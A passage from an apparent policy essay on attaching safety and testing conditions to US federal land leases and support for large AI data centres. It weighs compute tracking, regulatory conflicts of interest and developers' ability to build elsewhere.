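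None of these methods works on a facility that officials don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden facilities. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but located facilities containing only 15% of them. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 11,000-chip cluster described above would be close to that limit.

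The testing condition in Order 14141 was at least as important as any reporting rule, because even a perfect record of compute wouldn't show what a model can do.

### Would public help strengthen oversight or weaken it?

Supporters of conditions say public help gives the government influence and information it would otherwise lack. Officials can put a condition in a lease without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI models, and a tenant that breaks the condition could lose a very expensive site.

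Other industries have accepted similar bargains. Semiconductor companies that took money under the CHIPS Act had to agree not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the government could reclaim the money if they broke the agreement. Utilities that received grants under a 2009 smart-grid programme had to put cybersecurity plans in place. IFP uses these examples to show that such conditions are normal. They are good evidence that companies will accept conditions, but they don't show that the conditions made factories or power grids more secure.

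Critics worry that a government with a stake in an industry's growth will regulate it less strictly. The Energy Department's own history gives this some support. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, largely because they conflicted. Similarly, the Minerals Management Service collected royalties from oil companies while regulating the safety of their offshore drilling, and the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. In both cases the government decided that one agency shouldn't do both jobs, though this doesn't prove that the conflict caused any particular accident.

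AI policy is heading towards the same conflict. Order 14318 tells the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data centres. The department also runs CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and the main bills in Congress would give it power to block dangerous models. Political pressure could also make enforcement harder. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said he had personally pressed the energy secretary to make the Paducah project happen. An official who later wanted to close the site over a failed safety test would probably face strong opposition from local politicians.

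A government that wanted to restore the safety conditions in Order 14141 should keep the model testers out of decisions about land and money. The order partly did this by having the defence and energy departments lease the land while a Commerce Department institute tested the models.

Another objection is that conditions favour companies rich enough to meet them. This matters little at Paducah, where a small company couldn't afford the site anyway. It would matter much more if the government imposed the same security rules on every data centre that wanted a faster grid connection. Order 14141 tried to help smaller companies by telling officials to choose at least one joint bid from such companies, if they received a qualified one.

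The most serious limit on conditions is that a developer that dislikes the terms of a federal lease can build elsewhere. The five largest AI sites are all on private land. IFP's zones were meant to hold clusters about 50 times larger than any that existed in early 2025. Colossus 2 is already about a third of the proposed size, counting its cooling, and SpaceXAI built it without a zone.

Moving abroad is harder because, although Gulf states offer cheap energy and large investments, American export controls can limit the supply of chips, and IFP argues that data centres there would be easier for spies to attack. A company is unlikely to move overseas to avoid a modest testing requirement, but it might do so to avoid a condition that delayed a site by a year.

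Conditions therefore work best when the government's help saves developers more time than the conditions take. Officials should also settle them before signing a lease, as they still can at Savannah River, because they lose most of their bargaining power once a developer has its land and electricity.
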